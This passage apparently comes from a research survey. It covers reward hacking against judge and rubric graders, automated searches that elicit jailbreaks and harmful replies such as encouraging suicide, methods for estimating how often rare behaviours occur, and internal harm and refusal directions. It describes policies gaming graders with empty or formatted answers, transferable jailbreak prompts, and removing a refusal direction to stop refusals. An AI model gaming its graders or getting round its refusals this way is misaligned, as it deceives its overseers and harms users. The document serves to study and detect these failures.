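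Hiding the question from Qwen2.5-72B when it acted as the judge cut its average error rate from 87.6% to 0.0% on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning. Hiding the question may help more in maths because a judge that sees a maths question solves it, compares its own solution with the correct answer, and overlooks what the policy wrote. Having the judge reason in writing and vote over five attempts lowered the average error rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised that of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

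The judges had to say whether an answer matched a reference, and they got it wrong. Like KataGo's miscounting, this mistake recurs across many contexts, but it doesn't suggest that the judges prefer blank answers to correct ones.

Zhao and colleagues built the Master-RM graders by adding 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to the training data. None was identical to a test answer, so the graders had learned more than a list of strings to reject. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) set a harder test by using judges' own next-token predictions to generate short, natural-looking strings. They measured how often at least one string from a large pool made each of six general-purpose judges accept a wrong answer. The rate was above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set.

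That measure overstates the danger from any one string, since the median string succeeded 30.3% of the time. The strings worked much less well when the researchers added them to a full wrong answer than when they used them in place of one. The Master-RM grader was fooled by at least one string on only 2% to 10% of questions. Li and colleagues retrained another judge, Qwen3-30B, on strings from their search. None of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed with the retrained judge, compared with five of ten with the original.

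Newer graders are much less likely to accept the known near-empty answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 kinds of empty or evasive answer on 471 maths problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially only a lone curly bracket. Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two kinds, one on 1.5% of problems and the other on 0.4%.

But a judge that rejects known strings can still accept new ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, Omni-Judge almost never accepted the ten original answers, yet new strings fooled it on more than 96% of problems in three maths collections. In Zhao and colleagues' earlier tests, Omni-Judge accepted some of the original ten quite often, so the result may depend on how researchers present an answer to the judge.

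### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether training finds the flaws that are both rewarded and easy to produce. For each kind of bad answer, they calculated its exposure, the number of rewards it should earn in each training step:

exposure = 256 × (share of the policy's answers that are of this kind) × (share of these that the judge accepts),

where 256 is the number of answers per step. Their small policy almost never wrote such answers on its own, producing only 19 in 174,760 tries. The researchers therefore planted all 14 kinds in its earlier training data, at rates unrelated to how often the judges accepted them.

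Researchers ran 36 training runs against seven judges. Bad answers spread in 12 of them, and each time the first to spread was the one with the highest exposure, a measure that combines how often the policy writes an answer with how often the judge accepts it. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that answer in six of the 12 runs, and the policy's writing rate alone in two. In six more runs, the researchers planted just two kinds of bad answer, one that the policy wrote more often and one that the judge accepted more often. Exposure correctly predicted which would spread first in all six. For example, one judge accepted an opener 86% of the time and a lone bracket 69% of the time, but the bracket spread first because the policy wrote it much more often.

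Bad answers took off only on hard problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the policy answer each problem eight times. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer receives a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

The weight is about 1.9 when q is 20%, which was typical of the hard problems, and about 0.7 when q is 64%, which was typical of the easy ones. An accepted trick therefore changes the policy much more when most honest attempts fail.

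Exposure predicts only which answer takes off first. In three of the four two-answer runs where the judge accepted the rarer answer more often, that answer later replaced the one that had taken off first. The policy's habits strongly influence which flaw appears early in a run, but the judge's acceptance rates matter more later, provided the policy still writes the alternatives occasionally. The planted rates make these tests clean but artificial. Without planting, no bad answer took off within 300 steps, so the study does not show how rarer flaws emerge in ordinary training.

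### Shortcuts added to a rubric

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for a judge model to score against. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to such a grader:

J_biased = J_unbiased + α × b.

J_unbiased is the ordinary rubric score, between 0 and 1. The value of b is 1 if another judge model detects a chosen feature in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The bonus, α, was 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained a policy with 4 billion parameters on following instructions and on answering health questions.

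The researchers dated the start of reward hacking to the first training step at which two measures had both passed their thresholds: the gap between the biased and unbiased scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step. A shortcut's discoverability is how early hacking starts, and its exploitability is how fast hacking spreads afterwards.

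Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and task. It did not appear for blessings in the instruction task or for the fixed format in the health task, perhaps because the policy produced them too rarely. To explain the timing in the six cases, the researchers measured how closely each feature was linked to good answers during the first 60 steps, using an odds ratio. This is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. A value of 1 means no link, and a value below 1 means the feature is more typical of poor answers.

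| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, features with a higher odds ratio began to rise sharply earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to accompany good answers, training reinforces both. Self-praise tended to accompany poor answers, so training for quality initially worked against it.

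The pattern comes from only six runs, and further runs with other bonus sizes fit it less well. With α at 0.3, the format feature had a higher odds ratio (0.88) than particular words in the health task (0.79), but hacking started much later, at step 316 instead of step 133. The same reversal occurred with α at 1.0. These comparisons are between different tasks, which may explain the mismatch. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how often the policy writes a feature, which Lyu and colleagues found to be important.

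A larger bonus made hacking start earlier but barely changed how fast it spread.

| Feature and task | α | Start of hacking | Steps taken to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words, health | 0.3 | 133 | 29 |
| | 0.5 | 91 | 18 |
| | 1.0 | 70 | 20 |
| Fixed format, instructions | 0.3 | 316 | 140 |
| | 0.5 | 301 | 140 |
| | 1.0 | 262 | 143 |

The last column shows how many steps the feature took to go from 20% of answers to 60% in the health task, and from 20% to 30% in the instruction task. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in speed to how hard each feature is to write. When they asked the policy for each feature, it included the particular words every time but produced the fixed format only 66% of the time.

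GRPO's arithmetic may also contribute. Early in training, most differences in reward come from the quality of the answers, so a larger bonus has more effect on the update. Once the bonus accounts for most of the differences, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out its size. If eight answers are equally good and two of them have the feature, bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 produce exactly the same update. How fast a hack spreads is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the grader favours it, and cannot be used to calculate the exchange rate that a level 4 claim needs.

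Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searched training logs for hacking without being told about the bias. Its best version was good at identifying when hacking began, missing the reference ranges by a total of 11 steps over the six runs. It was less reliable at identifying the cause, and in the run that rewarded blessings, it described the hack as padding with commentary. Researchers who spot a hack in a log still need counterfactual pairs to establish which feature earned the reward.

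Sometimes the grader applies the rubric correctly but the rubric itself is flawed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes grader errors from rubric flaws in medical and scientific tasks. Stronger graders greatly reduced exploitation but did not end it. Even with those graders, evaluations that did not use the rubric found that training made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A rubric that mostly lists things to include gives a policy little reason to leave anything out. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring answers on a random subset of the criteria at each step, which makes it harder for a policy to rely on one template that satisfies every criterion.

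### Instructions trained on a judge's scores

Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, used training to probe a judge's preferences more indirectly. They trained one model to write a system prompt for each question, then gave the prompt and question to a second model, whose weights stayed fixed. A judge model, Command R+, received only the question and the answer, and scored the answer from 1 to 10. That score was the reward for the model that wrote the prompt.

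For each question, the prompt-writing model produced two prompts, p and p′, which led to scores R and R′. Training minimised

(R − R′ − β[ln(π(p)/π₀(p)) − ln(π(p′)/π₀(p′))])²,

where π(p) is the probability that the trained model writes p, and π₀(p) is the probability that the original model does. The loss is zero when the better prompt has become more likely by just the right amount. The researchers set β to only 0.03, so a small gain in score could outweigh a large loss of fluency.

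The trained prompts raised average scores on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended questions, for all three answering models.

| Answering model | Score without trained prompts | Score with trained prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.93 | 0.64 |
| Command R | 7.83 | 8.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.22 | 0.16 |

The gains carried over to judges that were not used in training. Command R7B's score rose by 0.49 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, 0.31 with GPT-4o mini and 0.42 with Claude Haiku. But the answers do not seem to have improved, so the judges must have been rewarding something else. Accuracy on maths and reasoning questions fell from 45.9% to 44.2%, and experts who did not know which answers came from trained prompts rated those answers 6.24 on average, compared with 6.22 for the others.

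Alazraki and colleagues think layout caused the effect, because the new answers to maths and reasoning questions had clearer sections with explanatory headings. This is plausible, but they did not test it by adding headings to an answer without changing its wording. Their evidence meets level 3's requirement that the effect extend to new judges, but not level 2's requirement that its cause be established. The effect on four judges from three companies fits Wedgwood and colleagues' finding that judge models agree with one another more than with people.

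The trained prompts alone reveal little about the judge's preference. The Command models' prompts read like sensible plans for an answer, while the Llama model's prompts repeated phrases and often made little sense to a human reader. Both kinds raised scores, so researchers have to look for the preference in the answers.

### Recovering objectives from checkpoints

Each of these studies started from a flaw that researchers had planted or already suspected. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, start from a finished training run and try to list everything it rewarded. Their method, Obj-Disco, uses checkpoints, copies of the policy saved at intervals during training. It approximates the reward by combining a few objectives written in plain English, such as "increase response length". A judge model scores each answer on each objective,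 and the method then adds objectives one at a time:

1. It takes a random sample of requests and selects those for which the current objectives predict the reward worst.
2. A language model reads how the answers to these requests changed from checkpoint to checkpoint, and proposes objectives that might explain the changes.
3. The method picks the proposal that most reduces the prediction error.
4. It keeps this objective only if several judge models score it consistently and its average score follows a smooth trend over training.

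To test the result, the researchers trained a new policy on the recovered objectives alone. They then calculated

Model-Fit = (average original reward earned by the new policy) / (average original reward earned by the policy trained on that reward).

Model-Fit exceeded 90% in every setting, including tests with three known objectives and tests with popular open reward models. This does not mean that the objectives explain 90% of the reward, because Model-Fit includes points the untrained policy already earned. If the untrained policy earns 8 points and the original training raises this to 10, a new policy that earns 9 has a Model-Fit of 90% after making only half the improvement. Adding 10 to every score would raise Model-Fit to 95% without changing the reward model's preferences.

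The results were more modest in a study with human participants. Chen and colleagues showed people an answer from the original trained policy and asked which of four other models had given the most similar answer. People chose the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time and the model from the next best method 27.1% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

Obj-Disco can reveal incentives nobody was looking for, which is its main advantage. In one case, the researchers trained a policy with an open reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In a typical run, Obj-Disco recovered three objectives: being specific and clear, writing longer answers, and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". The last had a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.35 for clarity and 0.27 for length. Over 34 runs of the analysis, Obj-Disco found a misaligned objective 58.8% of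 the time, compared with 44.1% for a list of 15 objectives written in advance. Asking a language model to read a sample of answers never revealed one.

The intermediate checkpoints seem to help, since the method found misaligned behaviour in three of four trials with them and in one of four with only the first and last checkpoints. But the case study had no comparison with a reward model known to be harmless, so the method's false alarm rate is unknown. Permissiveness may also be too narrow a description of the objective. A reward model that rewards doing whatever the user asks would produce the same trend on requests about crime. Researchers could check this by also comparing full answers with refusals on harmless requests.

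### What a hack shows about the policy

A successful hack is direct evidence that the grader rewards certain answers. The training method determines what the hack shows about the model that wrote those answers. In Alazraki and colleagues' experiment, the answering model scored higher because it was following better-chosen instructions. Its weights never changed, so the higher scores cannot reflect any new preference of its own.

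Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the policy, and the effects can persist without the grader. Wang and colleagues tested their policies on IFBench, a separate instruction-following test that gives no bonus for the planted features. The original model scored 31.7, compared with 33.3 after training with the unbiased grader and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus. On the health task's own test, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after unbiased training, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

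This damage does not show that the policy wants high scores. It could have acquired a habit of praising itself, or learned to work out what a grader rewards and supply it, and both would produce the same answers during training. A policy can write a lone bracket without any idea of a grader, because training has made the bracket more likely.

Researchers could test whether a hacked policy is aiming for high scores or only repeating a habit by telling it that a new grader penalises self-praise and rewards brevity. A policy with only a habit would probably keep praising itself, while one that aims for high scores should stop and write shorter answers. The model that Marks and colleagues trained to please reward models did more than repeat habits, but its training had included documents describing the reward models' biases, which an ordinary training run usually lacks.

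## Automated searches for misbehaviour in chat models

Training can give a chat model behaviours that nobody intended, and developers want to find them before users do. They can describe a bad behaviour in words and have a second model search for prompts that produce it. Unlike the behaviours in AuditBench, these were not planted, so researchers have to work out what a successful prompt reveals about the chat model's ordinary behaviour.

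### Training a model to write prompts

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li and colleagues trained "investigator" models to write a prompt, x, that makes the target give a particular reply, y. Training maximises

average of ln P(y | x) + β₁ × diversity − β₂ × surprise.

P(y | x) is the probability that the target answers x with y. Diversity is high when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts. Surprise is again the penalty for unnatural text, here calculated from the target's probabilities.

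If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt in proportion to P(x) × P(y | x), where P(x) is the probability the target gives to the prompt. A prompt that is 100 times as common as another but produces y only 1% as often would then appear as often as the other. The investigator's prompts would be a fair sample of the ordinary text that leads to y. But in one experiment, the researchers set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1. With those weights, being 100 times as common makes a prompt only about twice as likely to appear, so the results depend much more on how often a prompt produces y than on how common it is.

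The researchers trained the investigator in three stages. They first ran the target on ordinary text and trained the investigator to guess the prompt from the reply. They then had it write several prompts for each reply and trained it to favour the ones that were better at producing it. After this stage, some investigators just asked the target to repeat the desired text, which works on almost any model that follows instructions and so reveals little about the target. The third stage therefore penalised prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written. Later versions used other approaches, such as opening with a table of relevant facts. The final investigator was a mixture of all the versions.

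The researchers also tested behaviours with no fixed wording, namely common misconceptions and symptoms of mental disorders taken from a diagnostic manual. Given 25 attempts at each, the investigator succeeded at least once for 85% of the misconceptions and 81% of the symptoms.

These figures are less impressive than they look. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 7% would be enough to reach 85% in 25 attempts. The first stage of training alone reached 82% and 76%, so optimization added only a few points. Llama 3.1 8B was both the target and the judge that graded the replies, so the judge may have shared the target's errors. One successful prompt was a first-person story about a vampire bite. The target continued the story, and this counted as support for the misconception that vampire bites turn people into vampires, although continuing a story is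 poor evidence that a model holds a false belief.

Li and colleagues also trained investigators to find jailbreaks for Llama 3.1 8B, then tried the same prompts on other models. The table shows success rates on 50 harmful requests, broken down by the conversations used in the first stage of training.

| Model | Real user conversations | Synthetic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% |
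| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, prompt sent as a user message | 16% | 8% |
| GPT-4o, prompt sent as a system prompt | 28% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |

The real conversations may include jailbreaks that people wrote. Without these conversations, the prompts still worked on both Llama models but rarely or never on the others. Some of the tricks that transferred between companies' models may therefore have come from people, while the search itself mostly found weaknesses that the Llama models share.

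### When a behaviour is too rare to reward

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that an evaluation might cover thousands of examples, but a deployed model handles far more. A behaviour that appears in one reply per million has about a 1% chance of turning up in a test of 10,000 replies, but will appear about 1,000 times in a billion replies.

Rare behaviour also gives a searcher almost nothing to learn from. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour in 1 of 10,000 replies and an edited version produces it in 2 of 10,000. If the searcher samples 100 replies to each, it will find no examples of the behaviour 99% of the time with the first prompt and 98% of the time with the second, so the reward will rarely reflect that the edit doubled the rate.

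Transluce, a non-profit research lab, developed the propensity bound, or PRBO, to deal with this. A profile of the lab, 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, describes it as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language. The replies come from a "proposal" model that shows the behaviour more readily than the target does. As *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) explains, the reward combines a score for the behaviour with a correction for how likely the reply is under the target, so the searcher gets feedback before the target has produced a single success:

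λS(x, y) + ln P(y | x) − ln Q(y | x).

S is the behaviour score, λ is its weight, and P and Q are the probabilities that the target and the proposal model give to the reply.

Because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, the average reward over the proposal's replies cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of e^(λS) over the target's own replies. In the simplest case, every reply from the proposal model shows the behaviour and the score term drops out, so the average of ln P − ln Q is a lower bound on the logarithm of the rate at which the target shows the behaviour.

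Suppose the behaviour can take only two forms: reply A, which the target writes once in 10,000 tries, and reply B, which it writes three times in 10,000. The true rate of the behaviour is then 4 in 10,000. A proposal model that writes each reply half the time gives a bound of about 3.5 in 10,000. One that writes A a quarter of the time and B three quarters of the time gives exactly 4 in 10,000, because it produces the two replies in the same proportions as the target. If an edit to the prompt doubles both of the target's probabilities, the reward rises by ln 2, or 0.69, even if the target never writes either reply during the search.

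The judge supplies S, so if it mistakes harmless replies for bad ones, the bound applies to the rate of replies it labels bad rather than the rate of replies that are bad. The bound also applies to one prompt at a time, so a high value does not show that the behaviour is common across prompts.

Transluce used the bound to search for realistic prompts that elicit misbehaviour from Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. It found models that encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming messages. The realism matters because a model that gives bad advice when asked for it may only be following instructions. If a user describes a problem and asks for help, the harmful suggestion comes from the model.

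In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann describes preliminary experiments that vary features of the discovered prompts to see how each affects the reply. A level 2 claim (a nameable feature causes the effect) needs this kind of test. Schwettmann also acknowledges that the searches do not show how likely such situations are in the real world.

### A catalogue of unexpected replies

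Transluce's searches have since produced a public collection, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour, with over 175,000 transcripts. The patterns come from six open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of Qwen3.6. Some patterns are fairly harmless, such as making up a name for the user. Others are dangerous, such as encouraging suicide in a user who feels like a burden on their family. In one puzzling case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash responded in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma.

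The researchers searched in two ways. One used access to the target's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and the other generated and tested many prompts without that access. Gemma 4 31B judged the replies using lists of yes-or-no questions. The searches exploited gaps in these lists. An early version of the self-harm list, for example, counted putting ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation. People therefore labelled samples of the searches' successes, and a language model revised the list whenever the judge disagreed with the human labels. The researchers repeated this until the judge consistently matched the labels.

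Chowdhury and colleagues then grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many more replies to estimate how often each behaviour recurred. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others consistently. Resampling guards against counting prompts that scored well in the search by luck, so the catalogue has good evidence at level 1 (the input works on fresh samples). But Gemma was both the judge and one of the targets, and it may be worse at recognising its own faults than other models'.

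How often users will see a behaviour depends on both its recurrence rate and how common the prompts that trigger it are. If a prompt of a certain kind makes up one in a million messages and triggers the behaviour 1% of the time, the behaviour will appear about 10 times in a billion messages. The catalogue gives the recurrence rate but not how common the prompts are. The number of patterns found in each model depends partly on how hard the researchers searched, so it can't be used to rank the models by safety.

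Broader evaluations can give a different impression. Axios' *Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports on a Transluce evaluation in which leading models were less likely than earlier ones to explicitly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. Most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing farewell notes when the user was clearly distressed. These results don't contradict the catalogue, because a model can encourage suicide less often than its predecessors and still do so in response to a prompt that a search finds.

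### Searching for kinds of question

Users may never type a carefully optimized prompt, so in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for categories of question instead. A category is a short description, such as "the question is in Chinese and asks about family roles", that covers many possible wordings.

The researchers took 12 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023, including rules against being sexist, supporting illegal activity and claiming to have a human past. They trained one model to write categories and another to write questions within a category, using 1.4 million real user questions. For each principle, they also trained a reward model to score how badly an answer broke it. A category's score was the average over 16 questions and answers.

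One search method used reinforcement learning to improve the model that writes categories but left the model that writes questions unchanged, which kept the questions natural. The other method kept the five worst question-and-answer pairs found so far and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe what the questions had in common. It then wrote new questions that matched only some parts of the description. If the answers stayed bad after it dropped "the question is in Chinese", for example, the language was probably not essential.

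Both methods clearly beat random sampling with the same budget of 102,400 questions. On the principle against AI supremacy, the best random category for Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.9, compared with 11.7 for reinforcement learning and 10.9 for the other method. These scores use the Bradley–Terry scale, so only the differences between them are meaningful. Those differences may exaggerate the improvement, because the search maximised the same reward model that measured its success. The comparison also included questions that openly invited bad behaviour. The researchers ran further searches that filtered out such questions in order to find surprising failures.

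The filtered searches covered seven target models. When asked for a list of prison survival items, GPT-4.1 Mini often recommended illegal contraband. Llama 3.1 8B often wrote that AI would rule over or eliminate humanity when asked to predict the distant future.

A category supports a stronger claim than a single prompt because the claim also covers untested questions. If 16 differently worded questions produce similar failures, the exact wording cannot be the cause, which is a step towards level 3 (the effect holds in new contexts). A category also makes it easier to estimate consequences. If it covers 1 in 10,000 messages and the target breaks the principle in 30% of its answers to them, a billion messages will produce about 30,000 violations. Researchers could estimate both rates from a sample of real traffic, whereas a single optimized prompt would probably not appear in the sample.

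But a category can still score highest by chance. At 16 questions each, the budget covers 6,400 categories, so the best one should be retested on new questions. Its description may also combine features that matter with features that don't. Llama's category, for example, specified Chinese, a timeline format, advanced technology and a span of hundreds or thousands of years. Rahn and colleagues summarise the finding as applying to questions about the future, but supporting that broader claim would require tests on English questions and shorter time spans.

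Even a reliable effect may have an innocent cause, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that behaviour which seems concerning is often compatible with benign explanations. In the category study, Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about a childhood in China when asked for an essay on the Spring Festival. This breaks the rule against claiming a human past, but the model may have been writing the sort of first-person essay that schools assign. Asking it directly whether it had a childhood would help to distinguish a false claim about itself from an imitation of a school essay. Similarly, Llama's predictions may imitate science fiction. To find out whether it favours AI rule, researchers could ask it to choose between policies that give AI systems more or less power.

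### A map of failures

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, mapping prompts onto a grid with two axes. One measures how indirect a request is, from a plain question to a metaphor or hypothetical. The other measures how much authority is claimed in the prompt, from none to that of an administrator or expert. A language model scored each prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes, and the researchers divided the grid into 625 cells (25 × 25).

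Their search, an evolutionary method called MAP-Elites, keeps the most harmful result found in each cell and alters the stored prompts to fill or improve other cells. Two judge models scored replies from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score counted. The researchers treated any score above 0.5 as a failure. Each target received 15,000 prompts.

| Target | Cells filled | Filled cells with a failure | Average score | Highest score |
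|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 94% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 64% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72% | 0% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The study's figure of "up to 63%" coverage is the share of cells filled for Llama-3-8B, but a cell can be filled without a failure. GPT-5-Mini had the highest coverage and no failures. Llama failed almost everywhere the search reached, while GPT-OSS-20B's failures formed patches separated by safer areas. The search used the same axes, judges and budget for all three models, so differences this large probably come from the models themselves.

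The details of each map depend much more on the method. Each cell shows the worst result found, not a typical one. The search tried about 38 prompts for every cell it filled on Llama's map. If only 5% of prompts in a cell caused failures, 38 tries would still find at least one 86% of the time. A model that usually behaves well could therefore still produce an almost entirely red map. Averaging results over fresh prompts in each cell would describe the target better.

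Which areas of the map stay empty also depends on the search method. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly refines a prompt, filled 63% of GPT-OSS-20B's map, compared with 36% for MAP-Elites, but it found failures in only 73 cells, compared with 146 for MAP-Elites. Neither map shows everything the model does. Some of the study's comparison figures also need correcting. For a gradient-guided search on Llama, it reports 173 cells with failures, but the search's 7.2% coverage amounts to only 45 cells.

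The grader may have created other features of the maps. GPT-5-Mini's highest score was exactly 0.50 under every search method the researchers tried on it, and its average was 0.47. They describe its replies as consistent refusals, which should score close to zero for harm. The judges may have been using 0.5 to express uncertainty, in which case the scoring scale would explain the model's "hard ceiling". Only scores above 0.5 count as failures, so with a slightly lower threshold, part of a map that now looks completely safe could turn red.

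All three maps also have horizontal bands where scores change abruptly at particular levels of authority. Munshi and colleagues suggest that the models recognise authority in discrete steps. But the same language model placed the prompts on every map, and it may favour certain numbers or group different kinds of prompt at the same level. Having people or another model place the same prompts would show whether the bands remain. Replacing the authority axis with, say, the user's apparent distress would produce a different map of the same target. The broad ranking of the models is therefore better evidence about the targets than the shapes on the maps.

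### From search results to ordinary use

Some evaluation tools generate their tests without optimizing them against the target. Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, writes scenarios to test for a described behaviour, holds conversations with the target and has a judge model score them. Anthropic used it to compare 16 models on four behaviours, measuring the share of conversations that scored at least 7 out of 10. The scenarios are still artificial, but the comparison does not depend on how long a search took to find each model's weakest point.

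In a later extension of Bloom, the auditor revises its approach based on the scores of earlier conversations. Modified sampling also steers the target's replies towards the behaviour being tested, while excluding words to which the unmodified target assigns too low a probability. In tests on four small models and eight behaviours, the combination beat the original tool in 30 of 32 cases. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the average score rose from 51% to 100%. Revising the prompts alone raised it to 66%, and steering the replies alone to 99.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from changing how the target answers, rather than from finding situations in which it misbehaves without steering.

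The tests included a harmless control behaviour, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, which is a quirk of ChatGPT. When steered, Llama 3.2 3B received full marks for comparing the chemistry of browning food to the social life of a goblin tribe. This is not good evidence that Llama is fixated on goblins. The reply looked natural by one measure, since the unmodified model gave the chosen tokens an average probability of 74%. But a few unlikely tokens can introduce a strange topic and make the rest of the reply likely. Three tokens with a probability of 1% each are enough to make a reply a one-in-a-million event, however predictable the others are.

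*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely such induced replies resemble spontaneous ones. The researchers gave 20 real user prompts to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and collected 50 million short replies to each. They picked out replies with easily detected features, such as a swear word or a Chinese character. These replies are a true sample of how each behaviour appears spontaneously, so the researchers could compare them with the output of methods designed to produce it more often.

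One prompt asked what a slang phrase meant. In the spontaneous examples, the model swore while explaining the phrase. When a system prompt chosen by search encouraged swearing, the model abused the user instead, and when the researchers steered its internal signals, it produced gibberish. They measured the mismatch by KL divergence, here the average of ln(P_true / P_method) over the spontaneous replies. For the system prompt, it was about 25, so a typical spontaneous reply was e^25, or roughly 70 billion, times less likely under that method than under the true distribution. Training the model on spontaneous examples reduced the figure to 3.1 but took 3.7 million model runs, compared with 19,000 for the system prompt. Across 21 tasks, no method closely matched the spontaneous behaviour with few model runs. The methods that needed few runs also did poorly on two models with around 30 billion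 parameters.

Xun and colleagues also tested two behaviours from WeirdChat. The small model directly encouraged suicide in about 2 of every 10,000 replies and falsely claimed to have a body in about 9. When they explicitly instructed it to encourage suicide, it always did so in fewer than 10% of replies, the benchmark's minimum rate. A test that relies on direct requests can therefore make a behaviour look almost impossible to produce, even though the model sometimes shows it without being asked.

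Samples from a proposal model can still give a good estimate of a behaviour's rate if researchers correct for how they were chosen. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with importance sampling, which weights each harmful reply by P/Q, its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal model. In the earlier example with replies A and B, a proposal model that writes each half the time gives weights of 2 and 6 in 10,000, which average to the true rate of 4 in 10,000. If the proposal model only writes A, the estimate falls to 1 in 10,000. The method therefore needs a proposal model that covers all the ways the target misbehaves, but Xun and colleagues found that methods that use little compute often miss most of them.

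This correction gives the rate for a particular prompt. Estimating the rate in ordinary use also requires a realistic sample of prompts, which a search for failures does not provide. Anthropic warns that the frequencies from its audits are only rough, because it was looking for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to the models it was testing. A lower rate for another model might mean only that nobody found the version of the scenario that affects it most.

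OpenAI instead estimates how common behaviours are by simulating deployment with realistic prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that these estimates become less precise as behaviours get rarer. If a behaviour appears once in ten million conversations, a simulation of 100,000 has only a 1% chance of including it. A search might find an example much sooner, but to estimate the behaviour's rate in deployment, researchers would still need to know how often users create that kind of situation.

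## What happens inside a model when a jailbreak works

A jailbreak may work because the model no longer registers the request as harmful, or because it still does but this no longer leads to a refusal. Similarly, a bank clerk who cashes a forged cheque may have missed the forgery, or noticed it and paid anyway. We would judge the clerk very differently in these two cases, though the action is the same. Researchers can look for the corresponding difference in a language model's internal signals.

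### Directions and steering

As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, usually thousands of them. To find a signal for harm, researchers run the model on harmful and harmless requests and calculate

v = (average of h over harmful requests) − (average of h over harmless requests),

where h is the list of numbers at one layer and one token. They call v a direction, because adding it to h moves the model from its typical state for a harmless request towards its typical state for a harmful one. They usually scale v to a length of 1. For a new request, the strength of the signal is h · v, the sum of the products of matching numbers.

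Suppose h has only two numbers, which average (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), which scales to v = (1, 0). A new request with h = (4, 7) has a harm signal of 4, closer to the harmful average of 5 than to the harmless average of 1.

The signal might track something else that differs between the two groups, such as topic or phrasing, and even a real harm signal might have no effect on the answer. Researchers test for an effect by steering the model. They change h while the model runs, by adding a multiple of v or removing the part of h that lies along v, and check whether the answer changes. Arditi and colleagues (2024) used this method to find a direction that controls refusal. Removing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

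### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 appear to represent harmfulness separately from refusal, although researchers often assumed that the refusal direction represented both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the models' internal activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. The most informative cases were harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless requests that they refused. At the end of the request, activations for the accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests, and activations for the refused harmless requests resembled those for other harmless ones. By the end of the prompt, both resembled activations for other requests that got the same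 response, whether acceptance or refusal.

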